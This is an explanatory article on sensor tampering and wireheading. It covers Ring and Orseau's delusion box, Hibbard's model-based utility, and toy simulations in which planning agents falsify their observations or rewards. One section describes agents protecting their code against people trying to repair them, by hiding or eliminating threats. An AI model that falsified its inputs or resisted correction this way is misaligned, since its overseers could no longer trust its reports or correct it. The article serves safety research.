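# Scoring modeled world states instead of observations to prevent sensor tampering

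## Observations, hidden states and utility functions

Sensor tampering occurs when an artificial agent changes how its sensors depend on the world so that they report a better result than the real one. This can raise the agent's score whenever its objective depends on those reports. For example, a household robot that earns points while its camera shows no dirt can earn them by mopping the floor or by covering the lens. One family of AI safety proposals tries to remove this incentive by having the agent learn a model of the world, use it to infer the world's state, and score that inferred state instead of the sensor reading.

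The worry behind these proposals appears in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* recommends measuring an agent's performance by the states of its environment, because an agent judged by its own opinion of its success could reach a perfect score by "deluding itself". This advice is sound for a designer who can see the environment from outside the agent, but it is harder to follow inside the agent, which has only its sensors. Most of the vocabulary below describes that difficulty.

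### The loop of action and observation

At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation, which is whatever reaches it through its sensors, such as a camera frame, a temperature or a line of text. The sequence of actions and observations so far is the history, which Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, writes as $h = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_t)$. Apart from what its designer built in, the history is the agent's only information, so the agent cannot distinguish between two worlds that have produced the same history.

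A utility function $u$ gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The agent does not simply grab the action with the best immediate number. It looks ahead, weighs each observation that might follow by its probability, and assumes that it will go on choosing well afterwards. In Hibbard's notation the value at time $t$ of a possible future history $h$ is

$$v_t(h) = w(|h|-t)\,u(h) + \max_{a}\sum_{o}\rho(o \mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

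Here $|h|$ is the length of the history, $w$ is a discount that usually gives later steps less weight, and $\rho(o \mid ha)$ is the probability the agent assigns to observation $o$ if it takes action $a$ after $h$. To maximize expected utility, the agent takes the action with the largest sum, but the formula does not specify what $u$ should reward.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from a numerical reward, each observation has two parts, an ordinary percept and a reward $r_t$. The standard utility of a history is the latest reward received. This makes it a special case of observation-based utility, which is any utility function whose value depends only on observations. An agent can also have an observation-based utility without a reward signal. For example, Hibbard describes a goal-seeking agent whose utility is 1 at the moment its observations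 meet some test and 0 otherwise.

The usual equations make reward a function of the state of the world. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $r(s,a)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Its running example is the Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot with six joints that has to run as far as it can within a time limit. The notation works for this example because the simulator holds the robot's true position and can compute the distance from it. A robot in an office has no simulator to supply its true position. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute even an abstract reward, and that an agent with a broad enough range of actions could in principle tamper with it. Ring and Orseau formalize this possibility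 with the delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

Several papers on the problem start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out this calculation, but the definition is precise enough to allow proofs about how the agent would behave.

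### Hidden states, world models and beliefs

The hidden state is the condition of the world, which the agent does not observe directly and must infer. The standard formalism is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) gives a definition that includes a transition model $T$ and an observation model $O$. $T$ gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. $O$ gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ leads to state $s'$. An agent's world model is its learned account of how hidden states change and how they produce observations.

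One observation is rarely enough to act on. A frame that shows a bare floor does not reveal what lies behind the sofa, though a frame from a minute ago might. So the agent keeps a belief state, a summary of the history that it uses for prediction. In the textbook case this is a probability $b(s)$ for each hidden state, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule after every step:

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; O(o \mid s', a)\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)$$

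The sum carries the old belief forward through the transition model $T$. The factor in front gives more weight to states in which the new observation was likely, and the agent then rescales the results to add up to 1. The action appears in both $T$ and the observation model $O$, and its role in $O$ matters most for sensor tampering. Mopping changes the floor through $T$, while covering the lens leaves the floor as it was and changes how the camera's output depends on it, as described by $O$.

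Some world models do not assign probabilities to a list of states. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) deals with agents built on language models, and defines a world model as a predictor of the next observation and reward, given the current action and belief state. The belief state is text that consists of the task description and as much of the recent history as fits in the model's context window. Such an agent may predict very well even if nothing in that text gives a probability that the floor is clean. Scoring hidden states requires a model that represents the goal variable, which is the feature of the world the designer wants the agent to affect, and good prediction does not guarantee this.

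Model-based utility is a utility function that the agent computes from hidden states as it infers them in its world model. In the simplest version the designer assigns a score $u(s)$ to each state, and the agent averages the scores using its belief:

$$U(h) = \sum_{s} b_h(s)\,u(s)$$

The subscript shows that the belief comes from the history. $U$ is therefore also a function of the history, like the utility of a reward learner, and it uses no extra evidence about the world. Amodei and colleagues state the general fact that some reward function over actions and observations is always equivalent to optimizing the true objective, though it often involves long and complicated dependencies that make it prohibitively hard to use. Deriving that reward function takes a correct model and a correct score for every state, which a designer lacks. The result also shows that the two kinds of utility differ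 in their treatment of the agent's actions, which an observation-based utility ignores. Hibbard stresses that a model-based utility has to take them into account, because what an image reveals about a room depends on what the agent has just done to the camera.

### A robot, a room and a camera

Suppose a robot starts in a room that it knows to be dirty and can do one of two things. It can clean, which succeeds with probability 0.8, or it can tape a picture of a clean room over its own camera, which always works and leaves the dirt where it is. (Amodei and colleagues have a similar office robot, which might close its eyes, or cover messes with material it cannot see through.)

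Let utility be 1 if the camera image shows a clean room and 0 if it does not. Cleaning then has an expected utility of about 0.8 and taping has one of 1, so the robot tapes. The figure for cleaning is approximate because the camera can make errors. If it misreports the room one time in twenty, the expected utility of cleaning is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.77$. The robot's model and arithmetic are both correct. A robot with a worse model might have cleaned the room because it had not worked out what tape does. Limiting how much reward the robot can collect does not help. Amodei and colleagues consider this remedy for other kinds of reward hacking, but find that it does not stop a robot from closing its eyes.

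Now let utility be 1 if the room is clean and 0 otherwise. Cleaning then has an expected utility of 0.8, and taping has an expected utility of 0.

Bayes' rule shows why the picture no longer helps. After cleaning, a clean image raises the robot's probability that the room is clean from 0.8 to about 0.99, and a dirty image lowers it to about 0.17. Weighted by how often each image occurs, these two probabilities average exactly 0.8. After taping, the image is clean whatever the room is like, so it carries no information and the probability stays at 0. A robot that plans with a correct model can expect to raise its estimate only by changing the room, not by choosing what to look at. This argument requires the model to be correct, because a robot whose model treated the tape as a cleaning method would wrongly assign taping a high utility.

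Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter cite a well-known thought experiment as the human parallel to an agent that falsifies its own input. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asks whether you would spend your life floating in a tank, with electrodes on your brain giving you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. He expects most readers to refuse because they want to do these things, not merely to have the experience of doing them. In his 1989 version, he writes that a happily deceived man wants the things he takes pleasure in "to be so".

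Surveys mostly support Nozick's view that people would refuse to plug in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants in one study and 71% in another were against it. The entry also gives reasons to doubt what these refusals show. In the 84% study, about a third of those who refused had disregarded some condition of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Those doubts matter for Nozick's argument against the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, but the parallel with the robot requires only that someone can judge the machine before entering it by what would then be true of the world, and not by how things would seem from inside. Amodei and colleagues make a similar proposal for machines, rewarding an agent for the future states it anticipates. They compare this to a person who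 would probably enjoy an addictive drug once on it but still does not want to become an addict. The robot has one advantage over Nozick's subject, who forgets having plugged in, because the taping stays in the robot's history.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

Much of the later literature uses influence diagrams in its arguments. These are graphs with three kinds of node. Decision nodes, usually rectangles, are the agent's choices. Chance nodes, usually ovals, are variables the agent does not set directly. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, are what the agent maximizes. An arrow into a decision node marks information the agent has when it chooses. In a causal influence diagram, the other arrows represent cause and effect, so changing the variable at the tail may change the variable at the head.

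Researchers use these diagrams to work out which variables an agent could benefit from influencing. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues for the sake of what it leads to. Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from a decision to a utility.

When the camera image determines the robot's utility, the diagram has these arrows:

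- action → room
- action → image (by means of the tape)
- room → image
- image → utility

The room and the image both lie on paths from the action to the utility, so influencing either is a possible instrumental goal. The robot might clean or use the tape as a means to a clean image. Proving that it has either goal also requires probabilities and utilities, which the diagram doesn't contain. For example, if the tape holds only seven times in ten and otherwise falls off, leaving the camera facing the dirty room, taping is worth about 0.7 and the robot cleans instead, even though the diagram's arrows are the same.

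Scoring the room instead of the image replaces the arrow from image to utility with one from room to utility. No arrow now leaves the image, so influencing it cannot be an instrumental goal. The rule is useful in this direction because a missing path rules out a motive for every choice of probabilities. However, the conclusion depends on the diagram including every relevant path. If the robot also decides whether to clean again after looking at the image, there is a new path: image → second decision → room → utility. The robot may now gain by influencing the image. If cleaning again takes effort, the likely gain is in wiping the lens, because a clear view shows whether the effort is needed. A designer would welcome this, but the diagram does not distinguish it from taping over the lens, because the arrows are the same for both.

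The arrow from room to utility also doesn't show how the utility is computed. In a working robot, some process has to produce that number, and the arrow doesn't specify what that process is or what information it uses.

In a simulation, the programmer can compute the score by reading the room's state directly. In a real office, a person or a second camera could inspect the floor, but the score would then depend on what that person or camera observes, which the robot may also be able to influence. The robot could instead compute the score itself from its belief about the room. That belief depends on its history, including the images, so the images can still affect the utility through a path the diagram omits. The robot would also have to know which part of its learned model represents the room's cleanliness. Its designer has to write the objective before that model exists, and can supply only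 what Hibbard calls a specification, a description of the goal variable for the agent to match to something in the model once it has learned one.

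## The delusion box: why agents scored on observations falsify them

The robot with the tape had only one false picture available. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what a far more capable agent would do if it could replace its observations with anything it liked. They concluded that three of the four kinds of agent they studied, all modeled on AIXI, would falsify their observations. Two of those three receive no reward, so removing the reward signal would not solve the problem.

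### How the box works

Ring and Orseau split the agent's environment in two. The inner environment is the world proper, such as the room and its dirt. Between it and the agent sits the delusion box, which takes the inner environment's output $o^e_t$ and turns it into the observation $o_t$ that the agent receives. The box computes a function $d: O \to O$, from observations to observations, and the agent writes the program for that function. Each action therefore has two parts:

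$$a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle, \qquad o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here $a^e_t$ is what the agent does in the world, such as mopping, and $d_t$ is the program the box runs at that step. At the start, the box runs the identity function, which leaves every observation unchanged. A program that ignores its input and always outputs a picture of a clean room has the same effect as the tape. The agent could also write a program that keeps the picture and changes only the reward.

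The box stands for any control an agent has over its immediate surroundings. Ring and Orseau mention an agent that reprograms the hardware that delivers its reward. Hibbard calls the box, in a sense, a formal version of wireheading, a term that goes back to rats that neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centers. The box is more convenient than most real tampering because the inner environment has no access to the program and so can't react to it.

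All four agents plan with the look-ahead formula given earlier. They differ in their utility function $u$ and in the weight $w$ they give to future steps.

### Reward, a goal and correct predictions

The reinforcement-learning agent again takes its latest reward as its utility. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent gives the next $m$ steps equal weight. With the box, it can write a reward of 1 into every observation. However, it does not know at first that the box exists, or even that its actions have two parts, so it must allow for the chance that there is no box.

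Let $P(DB)$ be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau compare a pessimistic estimate of using the box with an optimistic estimate of not using it. Using it is worth at least $P(DB)$, which assumes a reward of 1 if the box exists and nothing if it does not. Not using it is worth at most $\bar r$ if the box exists and a perfect 1 if it does not. The agent is therefore certain to use the box once

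$$P(DB) > P(DB)\,\bar r + (1 - P(DB)), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The threshold is 0.5 for an agent that would otherwise earn no reward ($\bar r = 0$), about 0.67 for $\bar r = 0.5$, and about 0.91 for $\bar r = 0.9$. An agent that earns more from honest work needs stronger evidence, but the threshold stays below 1 unless honest work earns perfect reward.

The agent switches at these figures at the latest, and may switch much earlier. The perfect reward in a world without a box is only a conservative assumption. If the agent expects $\bar r$ from honest work whether or not a box exists, the condition weakens to $P(DB) > \bar r$. If sending a program to a nonexistent box also does no harm, any probability above zero is enough.

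Recognizing that the reward is meant as a sign of something else would not change how Ring and Orseau's agent behaves, because its utility is the reward number itself. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* considers an agent that does use its observations to work out what its goal is. Such an agent may conclude that its designers were satisfied by the reward being sent, and no observation can refute this.

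The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. It gets a utility of 1 when its observations pass the designer's test, which can happen only once. Each step of delay halves the value of passing, so the agent prefers to pass quickly.

Let $o^+$ be the shortest sequence of observations that would pass the test, with length $|o^+|$, and let $l$ be the number of actions the agent needs to pass it without the box. Programming the box to output $o^+$ is worth at least $P(DB)\cdot 2^{-|o^+|}$, and doing the task is worth at most $2^{-l}$. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

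$$P(DB) > 2^{\,|o^+| - l}$$

Suppose the test is a single image of a clean room, and mopping takes ten steps. Then $|o^+| = 1$ and $l = 10$. The threshold is $2^{-9}$, or about 0.002, so the robot will gamble on the box even if it thinks the box almost certainly does not exist. If mopping took two steps, the threshold would be 0.5. If it took only one, the threshold would be 1, which no probability exceeds, and the robot would have no reason under this argument to prefer the box. This last conclusion holds only if mopping is certain to work, as the formula assumes.

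The goal-seeking agent matters more for what follows than the reward learner does, because it shows that building the goal into the agent doesn't prevent the problem. A designer might try this after blaming the reward learner's behavior on the reward channel, which is an obvious thing to seize. The goal-seeking agent's goal is to receive certain observations, and the box provides them without changing that goal. The agent has no reason to go back and mop afterwards, since it can reach the goal only once.

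The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It starts with a prior probability for every program that might be its environment and drops those that the evidence rules out. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so if the true environment has prior probability $\rho(q)$, the agent makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ errors before it predicts well. For a complicated environment with a prior of $2^{-100}$, that is about a hundred errors. Many more environments contain some delusion box, and if their combined prior is 1/8, about three errors are enough for the agent to favor them. Once it gives them more than half of the remaining probability, it programs the box to output something predictable, such as a constant black image, and makes no more errors.

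The reinforcement-learning agent can falsify the reward and leave the rest of the observation alone, so it still sees the world accurately. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason and take in information. The other two agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer see the world.

### The knowledge-seeking agent

The fourth agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Its utility is $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior probability of the environments consistent with its history $h$. The agent counts only the utility $m$ steps ahead. It does best by making observations it cannot predict. If each of ten observations rules out environments with half of the remaining probability, $\rho(h)$ falls to about a thousandth of its starting value.

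The delusion box cannot help the agent distinguish between environments that contain a box, because the agent wrote the box's program and all of these environments predict the same output. While the agent observes only that output, $\rho(h)$ cannot fall below their combined probability. Observing the inner environment can lower $\rho(h)$ further, towards the probability of the one true environment. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau gives the intuition that an agent cannot add new knowledge to its environment because it already knows what it would be adding.

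Ring and Orseau argue for this claim only for an idealized agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, though its utility still comes from the original prior. They expect the learning agent to behave similarly. They conclude only that the agent will not use the box "consistently", so it might still use it occasionally.

Randomness is a more serious problem. Static on a screen is unpredictable at every step, so it keeps lowering $\rho(h)$ without teaching the agent anything about the world. In the MIRI interview, Orseau said that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments, that it might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this "self-delusion". *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) also says that noise distracts the agent from telling environments apart. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014)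 explains why the agent would abstain from using the box, but assumes that box programs cannot produce random output. A box with a source of random numbers could bring this problem back by letting the agent make its own static.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by having the agent maximize how much it expects its observations to shift its beliefs about which environment it is in. Static does not shift those beliefs, because a model of a noisy environment predicts static whatever its exact pattern. They show that this agent does not count noise as information and that it avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

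Even the repaired agent is no help to someone who wants a clean room, because its utility function does not include the state of the room. It would mop only if it would learn more from mopping than from anything else it could do, and it would have no reason to mop again once it could predict the result. Ring and Orseau nevertheless suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility and discount functions are very specialized, and that designers need a remedy that works for many kinds of agent. He proposes model-based utility instead. Orseau told MIRI that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent cannot satisfy by faking, though he was not certain. Hibbard's proposal would be a counterexample if it works.

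### What the argument takes for granted

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Hibbard agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs, despite their formal appearance, but notes that they work for any prior probability over histories. The conclusion therefore does not depend on AIXI's preference for short programs.

The first large assumption is that the agent has found the box. Ring and Orseau assume in a footnote that the agent has already explored enough to make $P(DB)$ as high as the argument requires. This is reasonable for a study of ideal agents with unlimited computing power, but it leaves open whether a computationally limited agent would find the box.

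Small simulations give some idea of what a limited agent does. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes a browser program in which an approximation of AIXI searches a grid for a tile that dispenses reward. In one demonstration, the grid also contains a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors. Once it does, every observation carries a reward of about $10^{16}$, the largest number the program can safely represent. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches normally until the sensor tile is within six steps, then heads straight for it. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action yields the maximum reward.

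Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, used the same program to build further versions. In one, the agent's reward depends on what it sees, and the tile makes everything look like gold, the sight that gives the most reward. This is closer to taping a picture over a camera, because the agent has to falsify its observations to raise its reward. On grids from 7 to 20 tiles wide, agents sometimes missed the opportunity to tamper, but those that planned far enough ahead took it consistently.

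In these simulations, agents tamper more reliably as their planning improves. The simulations provide little evidence about whether agents would discover tampering, because, according to Majha and colleagues, the agent knows the position of every cell except the dispenser from the start and doesn't have to find the special tile by exploring. The reward for tampering is also absurdly large at $10^{16}$, far above anything the dispenser gives. In Ring and Orseau's setting, an agent may already get 0.9 out of a possible 1 without tampering.

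The second large assumption is that the box works perfectly and costs nothing to use. The threshold formula extends easily to cases where this fails. Let $f$ be the average reward the agent gets from an existing box once it has allowed for imperfect results, effort and the risk of punishment. Repeating the derivation with $f$ in place of 1 gives

$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{1 + f - \bar r}$$

With $f = 1$, this is the original result. With $f = 0.95$ and $\bar r = 0.9$, the threshold rises from 0.91 to 0.95. When $f$ is no greater than $\bar r$, no probability is high enough for the argument to give the agent a reason to tamper. The robot whose tape held seven times in ten was in this position, because honest cleaning yielded a reward of about 0.8.

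So a designer who can make tampering unreliable or difficult can remove its advantage without changing the agent's utility function. This works best on easy tasks, because when honest work earns little, $\bar r$ is low and even a poor falsification beats it. The obstacles also have to hold up against an agent that gains by removing them. Ring and Orseau address a version of this problem in the second half of their paper.

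### When the environment can change the agent's code

So far the agents are immortal and risk nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau then move the agent's code into the inner environment, where other things can read and overwrite it. An imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is there. Each action gains a third part, the code that the agent proposes for its next step, and the environment returns the code that will actually run.

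For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. This agent can become too cautious to learn. Suppose one of its two actions makes the environment delete the agent's code for a step. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never tries that action again, so it never finds out whether the danger has passed. An agent this cautious might also never discover a delusion box, so the earlier argument depends heavily on exploration.

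Their main result in this half is that, in a special case, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves the same way as the survival agent. In this case, the agent's code can change in only one way, into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output a reward of 0. They also assume that the agent can still see the true state of affairs in the part of its observation that is not reward. With its original code, the optimal agent always programs the box to output 1, so it receives full reward exactly when its code is intact. The survival agent also has a utility of 1 exactly when its code is intact, so the two agents have the same utility.

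Ring and Orseau argue this for an optimal agent that already knows its environment, and consider it reasonable to assume that a learning agent ends up doing the same. The equivalence also depends on the simpleton's low reward, because the agent protects its code only to keep the reward coming. If the simpleton left the box at 1, the agent would lose nothing by becoming a simpleton. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes the reverse offer, in which an agent gets an extremely high reward for giving up its ability to act, and notes that a utility maximizer would accept.

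Designers should therefore expect that an agent that has falsified its reward may still do harm, unlike the simulated agent that lost interest in its grid. The agent in Ring and Orseau's second setting still sees the world clearly and has a reason to act on anything that might alter its code, which could include people trying to repair it.

The blind agents face a conflict, because watching for threats means letting real observations through. The goal-seeking agent may first look for a safe state and then use the box for as long as it needs. Ring and Orseau list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to reach such a state. If pursuing the goal in the world is dangerous, the agent has a further reason to choose the box. The prediction-seeking agent risks prediction errors whenever it learns about its surroundings. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, since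 it needs its intelligence to keep learning, but protecting its code is not enough, because an agent can survive without learning anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, had reached the conclusion about reward six years before Ring and Orseau. In a 2005 mailing list post, *Technical definitions of FAI*, he argued that even if AIXI worked exactly as Hutter specified, it would reshape everything within its reach to keep its reward channel at the maximum, with no regard for human lives or anything else. He gave no formal model, but Ring and Orseau supplied one and extended his argument to agents without a reward channel.

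The same post describes a failure that is harder to see from a utility function alone. A designer might prove that a self-improving version of AIXI will always maximize its "reward channel", intending the term to mean a big green button attached to the machine. The agent might then make the term refer to a counter in its own memory, which it can easily increase. Yudkowsky points out that the counter would still fit the formal definition, so the proof would not help the designer.

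## Hibbard's agent, which scores its model of the world

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent falsifies its observations because its goal is a pattern of observations. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, responded by proposing an agent that first infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes its utility from that model instead of directly from its observations (Hibbard 2012). He argues from two small examples that such an agent will not use the delusion box. The examples support his claim only if the agent scores the right variable in its model.

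Hibbard took the idea partly from watching his own thinking. While he wrote, his dogs were out of sight. Because he could not hear them, he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. He based that judgment on his mental picture of the house, which drew on earlier observations, rather than on anything he was seeing. He also points out that a film on television gives a viewer false observations but not false beliefs, because the viewer knows the film is make-believe.

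### Choosing a model and scoring its states

Whereas AIXI weighs many programs at once, Hibbard's agent settles on the single program that best explains its history. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a follow-up paper, writes the choice as

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q}\; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

The candidates $q$ are programs with finite memory and a source of random numbers. $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ produces the observations in $h$ in response to the actions in $h$. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent does, produces the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$.

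The other factor, $\rho(q) = 4^{-|q|}$, is the program's prior probability, where $|q|$ is its length in bits. An extra bit of program is therefore worth having only if it makes the history more than four times as probable. (With $2^{-|q|}$ the priors would not add up to a finite total, because there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits.)

Unlike AIXI's calculation, this search always ends. A table listing the observations in order is a program that is sure to fit the history. If the table takes $n$ bits, it scores $1 \times 4^{-n}$. Any program longer than $n$ bits scores less, even if it fits perfectly, so the agent needs to check only programs of up to $n$ bits. Hibbard acknowledges in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* that no real agent could run the search on a long history, because the resources it needs grow exponentially with the history's length.

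The second step computes utility. Let $q_0 = \lambda(h_0)$ be the model that the agent has learned from its actual history $h_0$, and let $h'$ be a possible continuation of that history. While producing $h'$, the program $q_0$ passes through a sequence of internal states $z'$, which the agent cannot see. The designer supplies a score $u_0(h', z')$, and the agent averages it over the sequences that are consistent with $h'$:

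$$u(h') = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid h', q_0)\,u_0(h', z')$$

This generalizes the average over hidden states from the first section. The score can depend on the whole sequence of states, so a designer could give a high score when a room stays clean all week. It can also depend directly on the agent's actions. The result $u(h')$ then goes into the usual look-ahead formula.

The agent uses $q_0$ to score every future it considers, so it gains nothing by planning to mislead its own later learning. If a plan would cause it to adopt a more favorable model next week, it would still score that plan with $q_0$.

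A drawback of committing to one model is that the second-best program has no influence, even if it is only slightly less probable. Suppose the cleaning robot has never covered its lens and its camera has never made an error. A program with separate variables for the room and the image then predicts no better than a shorter program with one variable for both. The formula selects the shorter program, which doesn't represent the room separately from the image, so a utility function can't score the room itself.

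The mathematics of planning with such a utility function is better understood. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a class of utility functions over histories that includes Hibbard's proposal, and they prove that an optimal policy exists. However, they take the utility function as given, so a designer must still specify the goal about hidden states.

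### What the designer has to know beforehand

How hard it is to write $u_0$ in advance depends on what the designer already knows about the environment.

A designer who knows the environment completely, such as a programmer who has built a simulated room, can give the agent a finished model and specify which variable to score. If the environment is arbitrary and the designer knows nothing about it, the designer can describe only the agent's actions and observations, not any hidden states. Hibbard accepts that his approach does not work in this case.

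An office robot falls between these extremes. Its designer knows that the world contains floors and dirt, but not how the learned program will represent them. The designer must therefore rely on a specification. Hibbard calls such specifications prior assumptions about the environment, and expects them to hold for agents that humans design to act in the physical world. If an assumption fails, the specification may match nothing in the model.

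Another of Hibbard's papers, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, says that a specification might be text, images, sounds, animations, tables of numbers, mathematical descriptions or virtually anything else. The paper proposes a simulator that would use a learned model to predict the future a planned agent would bring about, so that designers could explore it. The simulator labels the people and objects in that future by matching the specifications to the images and sounds the model produces.

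Hibbard uses that method to label a display, which is reasonable. Using it to choose what an agent is scored on would be risky. If the specification is a photograph of a clean room, a simulated camera with a picture of a clean room taped over it matches as well as a simulated clean room.

### Two guessing games

Hibbard's two examples avoid the matching problem by using tiny worlds made of Boolean (true or false) variables. In both, the agent scores by making one of its action variables match a hidden variable that it cannot change. It can also falsify its observations, in the first example by setting an action variable $b$ to true.

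In the first example, the agent must match a variable that it never observes, even with the box off. A simpler world of the same kind shows why the box is unattractive. In this world, the hidden variable $r$ keeps its value from one step to the next with probability 0.9 and flips otherwise. The sensor reports a second variable, $s$, which equals the value $r$ had one step earlier. By the time the agent's next guess counts, $r$ has had two chances to flip since the last value the agent learned, so that value is still right with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$.

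Now suppose the agent sets $b$ to true for one step. Its observation is then whatever it programmed, so it misses a reading. Before the following guess, $r$ has had three chances to flip, and the agent is right with probability 0.756. After $n$ chances the figure is

$$\tfrac12\left(1 + 0.8^{\,n}\right)$$

which falls towards 0.5, the success rate of a coin toss. Ten missed readings in a row bring it down to about 0.53.

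This blurring lowers the agent's utility. A guess scores 1 if it matches $r$ and 0 if it does not, so its expected score equals the probability the agent gives to the guessed value. Hibbard explains that an agent can increase its utility by sharpening the probabilities in the formula, which requires it to keep observing.

The agent does not mistake its own false reading for evidence, because its history includes the action $b$. Hibbard sees no contradiction with Ring and Orseau, because their self-deluding agents have utility functions that do not include actions.

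In the second example, honest observation scores 0.875 and delusion scores 0.5. A world with one hidden variable, $s$, is enough to derive these figures. The variable keeps its value with probability 7/8 and flips with probability 1/8, and the observation $o$ equals $s$ while the box is off. The agent sees $s$, guesses that it will stay the same, and is right with probability $7/8 = 0.875$.

With the box on, the agent's last genuine reading gets older at every step. After one missed reading, the agent guesses correctly with probability $(7/8)^2 + (1/8)^2$, or about 0.78. After five, the probability is about 0.59, and it approaches 0.5 if the box stays on. The agent loses utility at every step after the first and gains none from the box, since no setting of $o$ changes $s$.

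### Binding the specification to the wrong variable

The result of the second example reverses if the agent matches the designer's specification to $o$ in its model instead of $s$. This calculation is not Hibbard's, but it uses the same world, the same correct model and the same two-step formula. The agent's utility is now 1 when its guess matches the observation.

With the box off, $o$ equals $s$, and the agent still guesses correctly with probability 0.875. With the box on, the agent controls $o$, so it can program the box to output "true", guess "true", and score 1 at every step.

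| Variable the agent tries to match | Box off | Box on, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| hidden state $s$ | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| observation $o$ | 0.875 | 1 |

The agent in the second row still computes a model-based utility in Hibbard's sense, because its model predicts the observation and the agent averages over the model's state histories as the formula requires. It also correctly believes that the box is on and that it has lost track of $s$. So the protection in Hibbard's example comes from the choice of $s$, which computing utility from a model does not by itself supply.

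While the box is off, $o$ and $s$ always agree, so both agents make the same guesses and earn the same score, and the designer would not notice the mistake. The agents behave differently only when one of them can make $o$ and $s$ differ.

Partial doubt about the specification helps if there is enough of it. Suppose the agent gives probability $p$ to the designer having meant $o$ and $1-p$ to the designer having meant $s$, and weights its utility by these probabilities. Leaving the box off has utility 0.875 under either reading. Leaving it on has long-run utility $p + 0.5(1-p)$, which is larger only when $p$ exceeds 0.75, so an agent that is two-thirds sure of the wrong reading, $o$, would still leave the box off in this world. If $s$ is less predictable, honest guessing has lower utility and the threshold falls.

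*Save the princess*, a LessWrong post about giving AIXI a utility function, offers a proof that depends on the same condition. The title refers to designers who reward actions they imagine will rescue a damsel in distress, only for the agent to rescue a princess in the game Super Mario. The post argues that an agent with a "well-specified" utility function does not choose to build a delusion box. It gives each possible environment its own utility function, and the proof assumes that the designer identified the environments in which a certain action would build a box and set the utilities there to match. Then the agent takes the action only if it seems beneficial in some likely environment where it is not delusion. The proof is sound, but it assumes the step that fails when an agent binds a specification to $o$.

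### Wrong models and accurate ones

In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) agrees that a model-based utility requires an accurate model, which might seem to be the proposal's weak point, but replies that an agent without one will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, if he models a pistol on the table as a hair dryer, he may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

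This is a fair answer to the claim that observation-based utility escapes the problem, since a reward learner also plans with a model and can mistake a pistol for a hair dryer just as easily. But the answer covers only errors in the agent's predictions. Someone who models the pistol correctly will not try to dry their hair with it. An agent whose utility depends on $o$ turns on the box because its model is correct, so better predictions would only help it use the box more skillfully.

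A commenter on *Save the princess* makes a related objection about environments too complicated for the agent to model exactly. The agent must then evaluate its utility on approximate models, which learning selects for predicting sensory input correctly, not for getting utilities right. A model could predict the camera's output very well and still poorly represent the one feature of the room that the designer cared about.

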